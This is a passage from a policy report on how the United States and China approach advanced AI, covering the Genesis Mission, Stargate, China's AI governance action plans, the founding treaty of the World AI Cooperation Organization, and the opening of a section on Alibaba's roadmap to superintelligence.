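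| 24 November 2026 | Send the president the first annual report |

The challenges have to cover manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors. Outside companies and universities can take part, but the department must vet their staff, settle who owns any inventions and enforce export controls. Under the order, officials should also look for opportunities to work with scientists abroad.

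The mission's best-known goal is to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade". It comes from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), a statement issued the same day as the order, and does not appear in the order itself. The work would involve the department's 17 national laboratories and about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff.

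Doubling in ten years means growth of about 7 percent a year. The statement doesn't include a way to measure this, and the annual report only has to cover measurable advances, publications, prototypes and similar results. AI could easily double the number of papers without doubling scientific knowledge.

### What the Energy Department delivered in 2026

Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that the department had unveiled the platform and chosen its first research teams by the first anniversary. An unveiling is weaker evidence that the platform works than the demonstration due in August, which required it to work on an actual scientific challenge. The annual report goes to the president, so the department could meet the reporting deadline without publishing anything.

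On 22 July Wright announced nearly 300 projects in energy, basic science and national security, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). A smaller round in October brought the year's total to 297. The department's October package included $159 million for projects in their second phase and $96 million for early-career researchers, according to Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026). It also created a graduate fellowship with research at national laboratories and companies, according to the department's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026). Trump's order had called for such programs, so this is one instruction officials have clearly started to carry out.

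The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) came out in October, nine days after the renaming order. The awards are for AI in science, as they would have been under the old name, though the title could mislead a reader looking for a bid for superintelligence.

Wilkinson reports that around 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the mission, and that companies have promised $2.5 billion, partly as computing time and access to their models. About 70 organizations have joined a consortium to support the work, up from 40 in July. But both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and Senate appropriators proposed a ceiling of about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. "We are limited by funding," Gil told Wilkinson.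 *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil has also denied reports that the mission is taking money from other research.

### The Manhattan Project comparison

Trump's order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", which built the first atomic bombs. Also on launch day, the White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* named the Apollo program as the inspiration instead, and Wright mentioned both.

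The Genesis Mission resembles the Manhattan Project mostly in the institutions involved. Some of the national laboratories grew out of the wartime project, and the Energy Department still looks after American nuclear weapons. The department's launch statement for Genesis includes using AI to keep the nuclear stockpile safe and reliable, so the mission is partly military.

The comparison is poor in other respects. The Manhattan Project had a single product, and the US Army ran it in secret. It reached a successful test about three years after its start in 1942 and cost around $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money. Genesis has 297 projects spread over many fields, and its director calls it "a decade-long endeavor". It invites applications openly and offers student fellowships. The order uses the phrase "subject to available appropriations" six times, which is ordinary legal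 caution but does not suggest wartime urgency.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, had already proposed a quite different Manhattan Project for AI in November 2024. The first recommendation in its annual report was that Congress set up and fund a program to race to acquire AGI. Leading AI, cloud and data center companies would get multiyear government contracts. The Pentagon would also give the industry's supplies its highest priority rating, so suppliers would have to fill those orders first.

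The Commission's definition of AGI included systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what most people mean by superintelligence. A program to build them would effectively have been a state bid for superintelligence, with private companies as the contractors. But the Commission can only advise, so its proposal did not commit the government to anything.

Both proposals invoke the Manhattan Project, but the Commission proposes building AGI itself, whereas the Genesis Mission would use AI as a tool for discovering other things. Executive Order 14363 mentions neither "artificial general intelligence" nor "superintelligence". The target of doubling the productivity of American science within ten years would also be too low for a government that expected superintelligence by then, since machines far better than the best human scientists could presumably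 do much more.

### A state bid, or help for private ones

The Genesis Mission is not a US government bid for superintelligence. Trump's order tells the Energy Department to train models for particular scientific fields, and nobody in the program has instructions to build a general system that outperforms people at everything. The best argument for calling it a bid is that it might bring superintelligence closer. The order seeks "dramatic acceleration in AI development" as well as in AI's use, AI that automates research could help people build better AI, and work on semiconductors could improve the chips. But these contributions would be indirect, like those of a university that used AI to study proteins and chips.

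Stargate is better described as state support for a private bid to build AGI. Altman wants to build it in the United States, and Son wants to go beyond it. The government has given them a White House launch, promises of faster permits and now a site on federal land, while private companies make the investment decisions and own the computers. This is very different from a crash program under military control. In its Ohio announcement, OpenAI gives both "frontier training" and demand for its products as reasons for leasing the site, though the data centers may spend much of their time answering ordinary ChatGPT requests.

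This support is not enough to count as open pursuit on the five-step scale, because Trump talked about jobs, electricity and competition with China when he backed Stargate. The US government remains silent on superintelligence but gives practical help to companies that talk about it.

The help in Ohio also gives the government some leverage. As a landowner, the Energy Department could try to condition its cooperation on what the tenant trains there. OpenAI's announcement includes commitments on water use, energy costs, local jobs and community grants, but none on how powerful its models may become.

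## The Chinese position: AI as a public good governed in common

The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 calls on "all parties", down to individual citizens, to develop and govern AI together, and it never uses the words "race" or "competition". The plan formally came from an international gathering in Shanghai, the World AI Conference and its high-level meeting on governance, rather than from a Chinese ministry, but in practice it is China's plan. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference, and on 30 July China's representative at the UN sent the text to the secretary-general, according to the United Nations' *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* (2025).

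### What Chinese officials mean by a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily keep people from using it. Street lighting is a common example. An AI model that anyone may download comes close, because copying it costs almost nothing. Advanced chips don't fit the definition, because the supply is limited and a manufacturer or a government can refuse to sell them.

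The English translation is also stronger than the Chinese original. In the English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, AI "is" an international public good, but the Chinese wording in Huanqiu's *人工智能全球治理行动计划* (2025) is 也可以是, "can also be." Li told the conference that AI should become one, according to CGTN's *Premier Li Qiang* (2025). Chinese officials were stating an aim. It would have been a poor description of AI in 2025, because a few companies in two countries made nearly all of the most capable models.

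The plan has six principles: AI should do good and serve people, respect national sovereignty, support development, stay safe and controllable, treat countries fairly, and grow through open cooperation. *A new paradigm* (Liu, 2025), a defense of the plan by a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, treats the principle about development as central. The plan's 13 actions support this reading, since only one is mainly about safety.

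| Subject | Action numbers | What the plan asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and industry | 1, 2, 3, 9 | Faster innovation, and wider use of AI in factories, farming, schools and public services |
| Infrastructure | 4 | Clean power, networks, data centers and a common standard for computing power |
| Open source | 5 | Cross-border developer communities, shared documentation and compatible products |
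| Data | 6 | High-quality shared datasets, possibly through a global platform, with privacy protection |
| Energy | 7 | Efficiency standards for energy and water, low-power chips and leaner algorithms |
| Standards | 8 | Agreement through existing international bodies, with a strong role for industry |
| Safety | 10 | Risk assessment, testing, traceability and emergency response |
| The United Nations | 11 | The UN as the main channel, with a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI |
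| Help for developing countries | 12 | Joint laboratories, training, infrastructure and datasets |
| Companies and researchers | 13 | Regular exchanges across borders |

Some of the offers to share include qualifications that any government could use to withhold technology or data. The open-source action covers only "non-sensitive technology resources", and the data action calls for data flows that are "lawful" and "orderly" as well as free. Each state would decide what counts as sensitive or lawful.

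The article *From innovation to deployment*, in the Internet Policy Review, interprets the plan as a bet on spreading AI through society more than on breakthroughs at the frontier. That interpretation fits most of the plan's actions and would help explain why the drafters ignored superintelligence. But the first action calls for joint work on "cutting-edge innovations", and the second calls for breakthroughs in the technology itself.

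### From Xi's 2023 Initiative to Li's speech

Much of the plan goes back to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. In *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), ANSI, the main American standards body, describes the plan as a set of practical steps for carrying out the Initiative. China's ambassador to the UN had earlier asked for the Initiative's text to go to the General Assembly (Zhang, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

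The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is blunter than the plan. It states that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". It also opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries, and objects to monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology. It doesn't name the United States, but Washington had tightened its controls on advanced chips the week of its release.

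The 2025 plan drops those complaints and keeps only a mild call to reduce technology barriers. It also omits two of the Initiative's firmer passages on danger. One urged major powers to be prudent about military AI, and the other told research organizations to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The plan uses the vaguer word "controllability" instead. Gentler wording may have been easier for a large international meeting to endorse.

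China's ideas about institutions changed too. In 2023 it supported UN talks about a new international institution to govern AI. The 2025 plan backs two more modest UN projects, a scientific panel and a regular dialogue among governments. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a Fudan University report on the plan's first year, states that the panel now has 40 experts and that the dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026.

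Li took up the complaint about monopoly in his speech, warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" and "the preserve of a few countries and a few enterprises" (Sobhan, 2025, *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*). He mentioned chip shortages and limits on the exchange of talent, again without naming the United States. Li wanted wider access to AI, more joint innovation and common governance, and he proposed an international organization for AI cooperation, which became WAICO a year later.

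Li mentioned the dangers of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), deepfakes and the proliferation of AI, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). He said that society urgently needed more agreement on how to balance development and security, but reports of the speech don't include his view of where the balance should lie. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, so he may have meant accidents and misuse as well as threats to the state.

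### The case for governing AI in common

Supporters of the Chinese position start by pointing out that countries share unequally in AI. Yao reports that only about 1,500 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have enough digital material to train large models, and that developers train the leading models mostly on English and a few other Western languages. A hospital or court that works in another language gets a worse system, which may misread local circumstances. A country without chips, data centers or trained engineers can't easily build a better one. Yao worries that such countries will spend a long time supplying data, buying finished products and following rules that others wrote.

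If foreign AI systems affect how a country's people learn, work and get medical care, its government has a good claim to help write the rules. Every state has a seat at the UN, whereas groups like the G7 include only a few rich ones. Many governments seem to want a say. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-led resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. By Yao's count, 143 states sponsored or supported it. Cameroon's telecommunications minister said at the 2026 Shanghai conference that global governance must not marginalize developing countries, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026).

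Common rules make sense because the harm from AI crosses borders. If one country regulates strictly and its neighbor doesn't, a company can train its models in the lenient country and sell them in both. Yao warns that this could start a race to the bottom. Superintelligence would be the extreme case, since a system nobody could control would endanger countries that had no part in building it. But common rules only help if they bind the countries with the most advanced AI. The United States has rejected global governance of AI, so a framework adopted by most of the world could still exclude the leading American companies.

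These arguments don't imply that anyone should refrain from building superintelligence. Li objected to exclusivity, so a country could satisfy him by sharing its AI with everyone, however powerful it was. A government that hoped for a ban would be unlikely to begin by declaring an equal right to develop AI, as the 2023 Initiative does, although that right doesn't rule out a ban that applies equally to every country.

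### What the safety clauses ask for

Most of the plan's content on safety is in its tenth action, a single paragraph. Governments would assess risks early and prepare responses. They would sort AI systems into categories and tiers, presumably with stricter management for the riskier ones, and build a system for testing them. Countries would have emergency procedures ready and share information about the threat when something went wrong. Traceability would let investigators follow harmful material back to the service that produced it, which the drafters see as a way to prevent misuse. The drafters also want more research investment to make AI safer and easier to interpret.

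Under other actions, public agencies should regularly check the safety of the AI they use in health care, education and transport, and open-source communities should follow technical safety guidelines. Countries leading in AI would help build platforms for recognizing one another's safety assessments, so a developer who had passed a test in one country might not have to repeat it in another. This would also make AI products easier to export.

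These proposals fall well short of regulation. The plan does not say who would test models or what standard they must meet, and a developer whose model failed a test would face no penalty. It asks countries only to "explore" tiered management and traceability, and it sets no deadlines.

The plan does not mention AGI, superintelligence or loss of control in either its English or its Chinese text. Its closest references to loss of control are the phrases "unprecedented risks" and "controllability". Neither text limits how capable a system may become or how much computing power a developer may use to train it. Li went a little further the same day when he said that AI must remain a tool for humans to harness and control, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025). The plan does not make that principle a duty for anyone.

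The plan's drafters probably knew about the issue. A commentary on LINE Today that welcomed the plan described AI as fast approaching a "technological singularity", a point at which technological growth becomes uncontrollable and irreversible. A year later, Yao devoted several pages to the risk of losing control of AGI. Yao wants countries to agree on red lines where human survival is at stake, and wants people to keep the power to override AI in extreme situations. Yao's examples of unacceptable risks are failures of highly autonomous systems, errors by autonomous weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. They do not include building AGI itself. Yao also warns that adopting strict rules too early could deprive countries of AI's benefits. The 2025 drafters probably had similar priorities, and they were writing for developing countries that mostly wanted access to AI.

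The tenth action has led to some practical work. Ministers from China and Southeast Asia agreed to promote a joint AI safety network, according to Yao. It would cover safety assessment, early warnings about risky models, deepfake detection and emergency coordination. These measures are useful for managing existing AI, but they wouldn't stop anyone from training a more powerful system.

### Influence, exports and the lack of duties

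Critics think the language of sharing mainly serves Chinese power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, argues that China sees AI governance as a way to entrench state control and wants global norms to mirror the Communist Party's norms at home. It says China has so far pursued this strategy through infrastructure exports and the growing presence of its companies abroad, and now also uses diplomacy. Carnegie's Arindrajit Basu, quoted in India's World, thinks Beijing hopes that developing countries will accept its "state-centric governance vision of technology". Tao (2025), in *South-South cooperation*, describes a broader contest between China and the United States for influence and markets.

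The plan gives these critics some support. Its measures for developing countries include "supply-demand matchmaking events for the AI industry", which sound like trade fairs. Its principle of sovereignty protects governments from outside interference in how they use AI, but it does little for citizens whose own government uses AI to watch them.

Yao's list of China's contributions to AI as a public good supports the critics even more. It includes Tencent's planned cloud center in Saudi Arabia, part of an investment of more than $150 million, as well as Alibaba's second data center in Dubai and new TikTok servers in Thailand. These are ordinary commercial investments whose owners can turn away customers who don't pay. Yao also describes open-source ecosystems as "a core advantage for Chinese enterprises going global".

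Other entries on the list fit the idea of a public good much better. A team in Uganda used Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, to build a model that covers 31 Ugandan languages. Singapore's national AI program switched to Qwen from a model made by the American company Meta. By February 2026, Qwen models had been downloaded more than a billion times. Alibaba presumably gains customers and prestige, but the Ugandan team can keep using its copy whatever Alibaba or Beijing later decides. A ministry that runs its services on a Chinese company's cloud has no such protection, so dependence is a much more serious worry with cloud services than with open models.

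Chinese scholars reply that cooperation need not create dependence. Yao thinks China's projects should be open to every willing country and should not require partners to cut ties with other suppliers or adopt a particular political system. They should also build local skills so that partners can provide for themselves instead of relying on aid. These principles would be good tests of actual contracts, but Yao presents them as guidance for China, not as findings about what Chinese companies have done. Yao also concedes that the effectiveness of some projects still needs to be tested in operation.

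Commercial motives don't discredit the offer by themselves. The American export program also openly mixes them with foreign policy, and a country that needs a data center may not care why someone is willing to build it. It is reasonable to give a young plan time, but its lack of binding duties on any country, including China, is harder to defend, because the argument for common rules depends on countries following them. Yao thinks a single demanding set of global rules is unlikely in the near term and would start with narrow prohibitions that everyone can accept, in areas such as cyberattacks and disinformation. Tsinghua CISS's *China's vision for global AI governance* defends the plan as a move toward practical cooperation, arguing that governance succeeds through institutions and not declarations.

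### The July 2026 cooperation plan

The next plan, on AI cooperation and development, came directly from the Chinese government. The National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) and other departments released it at the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026). It has eight initiatives, on data, computing power, open-source ecosystems, industrial uses, talent, standards, safety governance and ethics. Its stated purpose is still to make AI an international public good, an idea that Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) credits to Xi.

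The new plan focuses more on carrying out projects than the 2025 plan did. China would set up international platforms for industrial cooperation and promote AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, according to Lexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026). The 2025 plan didn't mention agents. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) describes the new plan as "unmistakably" a to-do list for WAICO, although the plan doesn't name the organization.

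The approach to safety hardly changed. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance summarizes the safety initiative as a call for international cooperation and open platforms to share best practices, which repeats almost word for word the last sentence of the tenth action from 2025. A separate plan on AI ethics came out the same day under the guidance of China's industry ministry. It includes tiered risk control, but asks countries to act "in light of their national conditions", according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026).

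Xi made more specific promises in his speech at the conference, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026). He pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and AI application centers with six groups of countries, including the African Union. He also promised 30 countries access to MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system. Outsiders can check these promises, unlike most of the 2025 plan. MAZU was already running in seven countries by April 2026, according to Yao. The training will have to expand considerably. A workshop in Shanghai in October 2025 had 38 participants, and China would have to hold about 26 of that size every year to reach 5,000 in five years.

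Xi also revived the demand, missing from the 2025 plan, that AI stay "always under human control", and he called for measures to "forestall loss of control". In the same speech he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, almost certainly a reference to American export controls. He did not mention AGI or superintelligence, and he did not name any kind of AI system that countries should not build.

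## The World AI Cooperation Organization: from proposal to treaty

Li Qiang proposed an international AI organization in July 2025, and it had a founding treaty within a year. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the day before Xi's speech there. China's plans had only asked governments to cooperate. The treaty binds the states that ratify it, but it imposes very few legal duties on them.

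### From speech to signing ceremony

When Li made the proposal, his government was already considering Shanghai for the headquarters. Xi presented the idea to other leaders on 1 November 2025 at the summit of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies that includes the United States, in Gyeongju, South Korea. He hoped the organization would provide public goods through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technological standards, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The treaty's functions include coordinating nearly the same three things, so the drafters seem to have followed Xi's description closely.

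Preparations sped up after China and Zambia promoted helping developing countries with AI at UN headquarters in New York, according to Caixin Global, a Chinese business news outlet. Still, TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) notes that before the ceremony, no country had formally announced that it would join. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. Deputy prime ministers signed for Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, most of them through diplomats in China.

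Chinese officials call the first 29 signatories founding members, but a state usually has to ratify a treaty, not just sign it, to become a party. In many countries, ratification requires a vote in parliament. The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece who reviewed its main articles. Writing in late August, Magliveras treated entry into force as still to come. The low threshold lets WAICO start early, though possibly with very few members.

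### Who signed and who stayed out

By the end of July, 37 countries had signed:

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
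| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The full list comes from SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. SESEC, a European project that follows technical standards in China, counts Russia as Asian. The Chinese foreign ministry confirms the total of 29 but names only China and five others. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), an official notice reposted by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, names all eight later signatories. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body for former Soviet states, confirms four more founders: Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan.

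Some early accounts got the membership wrong. *WAICO emerges* (Hárs, 2026) listed all but three of the countries in ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional association, as members, but Vietnam and Brunei did not sign until two weeks after the ceremony.

A Chinese government-linked center estimates that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, according to SESEC. The population estimate is a little high. National figures add up to about 40 percent of the world's people, more than two-fifths of whom live in China.

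The United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and every EU member had not signed. India was the largest country that had not signed. Hárs, a Hungarian specialist in international law, thinks Pakistan's membership and India's interest in European-style regulation helped keep India out. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are both spending heavily on data centers, had not signed either. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference, but Thailand did not sign. Ten African countries joined at the ceremony, which Hárs considers surprisingly few given China's perceived influence on the continent.

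### Purposes, votes and money

According to Magliveras, Article 2 of the agreement gives WAICO four purposes: to make people-centered AI available to all, expand international cooperation, narrow the gap between countries in access to AI, and address the risks together. Article 3 limits its work to civilian AI and adds more practical functions, such as training, support for open-source software and the coordination of technical standards. WAICO would also match countries that need AI products with those that supply them, much like the matchmaking events in China's 2025 plan.

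The organization has two organs, a Council in which all members sit and a Secretariat that carries out the Council's decisions. The Council meets in full every year and elects a chairperson, taking fair regional representation into account. It can set up working groups and admit observers, including states that don't want to join. Any state may apply for membership. The agreement sets no criteria, but the Council must approve each application. A member can leave by giving at least a year's notice.

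Members decide by consensus where they can. If they can't, a draft passes with two-thirds of the members present and voting, as long as at least two-thirds of all members attend. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could be enough in an organization of 29, but the correct number is 14 if everyone present votes, because the quorum would be 20. With 37 members, the quorum would be 25 and 17 votes could pass a draft. Magliveras also worries that a single vote could decide if only three states ratified, but that could only happen if just two members attended and one abstained.

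China has one vote under these rules and cannot pass a decision alone, but it could have more influence over the budget. Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on the classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The Council may also adjust contributions for a country's level of development and ability to pay. Governments, companies and individuals can give money if the Council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's purposes. An AI developer could help fund an organization that coordinates AI standards. Magliveras doesn't describe a cap on such gifts, so protection against distortion depends on how strictly the Council applies the condition.

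WAICO is legally an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It is not part of the UN system, although one of its functions is to promote convergence with UN work on AI. Officials in Beijing have not ruled out making it a UN body later, according to *China's Bid for an AI World Order* (Dergay, 2026), an opinion article in The Astana Times. For now, UN members that object to WAICO have no say over its budget or decisions, and the UN does not have to adopt anything WAICO produces.

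### What WAICO can make its members do

Magliveras describes no article that lets WAICO inspect a laboratory or data center, license a model, limit computing power or punish a member, and mentions companies only as possible donors. None of the listed functions would let the Council tell developers such as Alibaba what they may build.

The agreement asks WAICO to "align and coordinate" rules and technical standards, which suggests persuasion rather than compulsion. Magliveras nevertheless thinks the organization might one day produce legally binding principles without a new treaty. But two-thirds of the Council could bind the other members only if the agreement obliged them to follow the Council's decisions, and none of the provisions Magliveras sets out does that. A government that disliked a rule could also leave after a year.

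Voluntary standards can still have effects. Vladimir Norov, a former head of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (a security and economic group that includes China and Russia), told Xinhua that WAICO would connect different approaches through compatible standards and mutual recognition of risk assessments, much as the 2025 plan had proposed. If most members bought systems that met a WAICO standard, suppliers would have a commercial reason to follow it even though no law required it.

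The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear programs, has much stronger powers because they rest on a specific promise. Under the non-proliferation treaty, states that have promised not to make nuclear weapons must accept the agency's safeguards. Each state declares its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors compare the state's records with their own measurements on site, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. If a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006.

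The IAEA cannot force its way into a site, and the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty voluntarily open only some of their civilian facilities to inspection. Yet a government that secretly diverts uranium runs a real risk that inspectors will catch it.

WAICO's members have made no comparable promise to refrain from building any kind of AI, so inspectors hired by the Council would have nothing to verify. WAICO is closer to the other half of the IAEA's work, which is helping countries use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power generation.

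### Xi's speech and Guterres's support

Xi opened the Shanghai conference in person for the first time on 17 July and called WAICO's founding "an important milestone in the history of AI development". He described it as China's answer to a call from the Global South (developing countries), according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said that AI was moving from the digital world into the physical one and that countries should seize the opportunity to work together and put it to use, according to Sixth Tone's *China-Proposed Global AI Organization Launched at WAIC*. Li had given the opening speech a year earlier, so Xi's appearance clearly signaled how much the Chinese government cared about the project.

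The most definite offers in the speech, including the 5,000 training places and the weather-warning system, came from China rather than WAICO, and China could carry them all out without the organization. Dergay points out that it is also unclear whether the training will mean degrees, scholarships or short courses. A week-long seminar would do much less than a degree program for a country that lacks AI engineers.

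UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and spoke at the conference the next day. According to Xinhua, he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said that AI governance could not be left to a handful of countries or companies. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said. Hárs found no explicit endorsement of WAICO in his remarks. The two accounts are compatible, because Guterres could explain the organization's origin and welcome the reason for it without asking anyone to join.

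Guterres was warmer about China's open-source models, which he praised as valuable for the world, according to Caixin Global. He also wanted countries to recognize one another's standards for testing models, identifying risks and assigning liability. This proposal is more specific than anything on safety in WAICO's purposes. But his main question was whether AI would narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and he too treated AI development as something to share more fairly.

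Other leaders had more practical hopes. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a regional office. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power. Providing that access would cost China much more than running training seminars.

### How outsiders responded

Washington and EU governments stayed out of WAICO. TNW, drawing on Reuters, reported that at a UN meeting on AI the week before the signing, American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Chinese officials offered their cheap, open models as a public good. The American argument applies poorly to WAICO, which can't regulate anyone. Competition with China is a more plausible reason for the United States to keep its distance. The State Department has its own international project, Pax Silica, a declaration on AI and secure supply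 chains that 25 countries had signed by October.

European countries have another reason for caution. The EU already has a binding AI law, and the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organization, has adopted a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy. Hárs complains that the statements about WAICO barely mentioned human rights, apart from a vague reference to safe use. Beijing has not ruled out EU membership, according to Dergay, but EU governments would have to explain what they gained from joining.

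In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert views from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that WAICO could make state control of information seem normal. Caster thinks it can do this without replacing existing bodies, by training officials, bringing governments together and shaping technical standards. Its members can then promote the same approach in more powerful organizations. CEIAS researcher Veronika Blablová is less sure that WAICO is mainly about norms and, on present evidence, considers it mostly a framework for AI projects that China was already running with individual countries.

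Blablová's description fits WAICO's first weeks better, since Xi's pledges were Chinese programs and the organization had no record of its own. But Caster is describing a slow process that would not be visible within a few weeks.

### A voice for excluded countries or a Chinese-led bloc

Supporters think WAICO gives developing countries a say they lack elsewhere. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a Tsinghua University podcast, presents the organization as strengthening their representation, though its host asks whether Americans will see a geopolitical instrument or a public good. The rules support the claim about representation, because Lesotho's vote counts as much as China's and countries without an advanced AI company can propose standards, which smaller groups of rich countries have never offered them.

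Critics also have good evidence. China proposed the organization, hosts it and is by far its strongest member in AI. Hárs compares it with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded after Western governments refused to give up their leading positions in older financial institutions. WAICO's appeal has been more limited than that of the bank, which Britain, France and Germany all joined at its founding despite American objections. Hárs also argues that Kenya and Ethiopia had little choice about signing because of their debts to China. That is conjecture, and it is hard to reconcile with the many other African countries that borrowed from China but did not sign.

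"Bloc" is too strong a word if it means that members have to choose a side. Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration about three weeks before the WAICO agreement, and in October it was still the only country in both, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, from the British defense think tank RUSI. Its two national supercomputers run on American chips, and its main Kazakh-language models are built on Meta's. At the time of the Shanghai conference, it also signed more than 70 contracts with Chinese partners worth over $15 billion, according to Dergay. Kazakhstan's case shows that WAICO's rules don't require members to use only Chinese suppliers, though one country can't prove that every member has the same freedom.

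Beijing responds to talk of a bloc by saying that Chinese models are open source, so nobody needs its permission to use them. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also wrote for the CEIAS collection, thinks China wants to make such models the global default, but she adds that their openness makes it hard to charge for them. Openness also doesn't prevent other kinds of influence. A member whose officials all trained in Shanghai, and whose standards all come from Chinese drafts, may follow China's lead without any pressure.

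The organization can therefore give poor countries a voice and China more influence at the same time. Conflicts between their interests are the better test. If the Council adopted a standard that Chinese companies opposed, or the Secretariat helped a member replace a Chinese supplier, the critics' case would be much weaker.

### What joining implies about superintelligence

Joining WAICO does not commit a state to any view on superintelligence. None of the purposes or functions that Magliveras lists concerns AGI, superintelligence or a limit on AI capabilities. Members agree to address AI's risks together, but this commitment is about AI in general, so it does not place them at step three of the scale, managing the risks of superintelligence. Xi called for preventing loss of control in a speech the next day, but the speech created no duty for the other signatories.

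Governments that wanted to build superintelligence and governments that wanted to ban it could both sign the agreement in good faith. If a member's armed forces tried to build it, the project would fall outside WAICO's work, because the organization deals only with civilian AI.

Governments that want a ban on superintelligence could still use the yearly Council meeting to propose a declaration against pursuing it, which they could pass with two-thirds of the votes. Most members have no realistic prospect of building superintelligence themselves, and countries without nuclear weapons used the UN in a similar way to build opposition to the bomb. The declaration would not bind American companies, because the United States is not a member, so its supporters would need to persuade China first.

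## Alibaba's roadmap to superintelligence and Beijing's response

On 24 September 2025, almost ten months before governments signed the WAICO treaty, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke at Alibaba Cloud's annual Apsara Conference in Hangzhou. He said that AGI "now appears inevitable" ("a certainty" in another translation) and called it "a new beginning", according to the full English transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*. He said AI would then advance to superintelligence, which he described as surpassing human cognition and being able to improve itself.

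Wu expected AGI to free people from 80 percent of routine work. He thought superintelligence would create "super scientists" and engineers, who would make breakthroughs in medicine, clean energy and interstellar travel. But he mostly predicted where AI was going, and did not promise that Alibaba would build superintelligence itself. He came closest when he said he hoped the company's investment would help "welcome the era of ASI".

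### What the three stages claim

| Stage | Wu's summary | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence of intelligence | Learning from humans | Picks up general abilities from the knowledge people have put into text |
| Autonomous action | Assisting humans | Breaks a goal into steps, uses tools and writes code |
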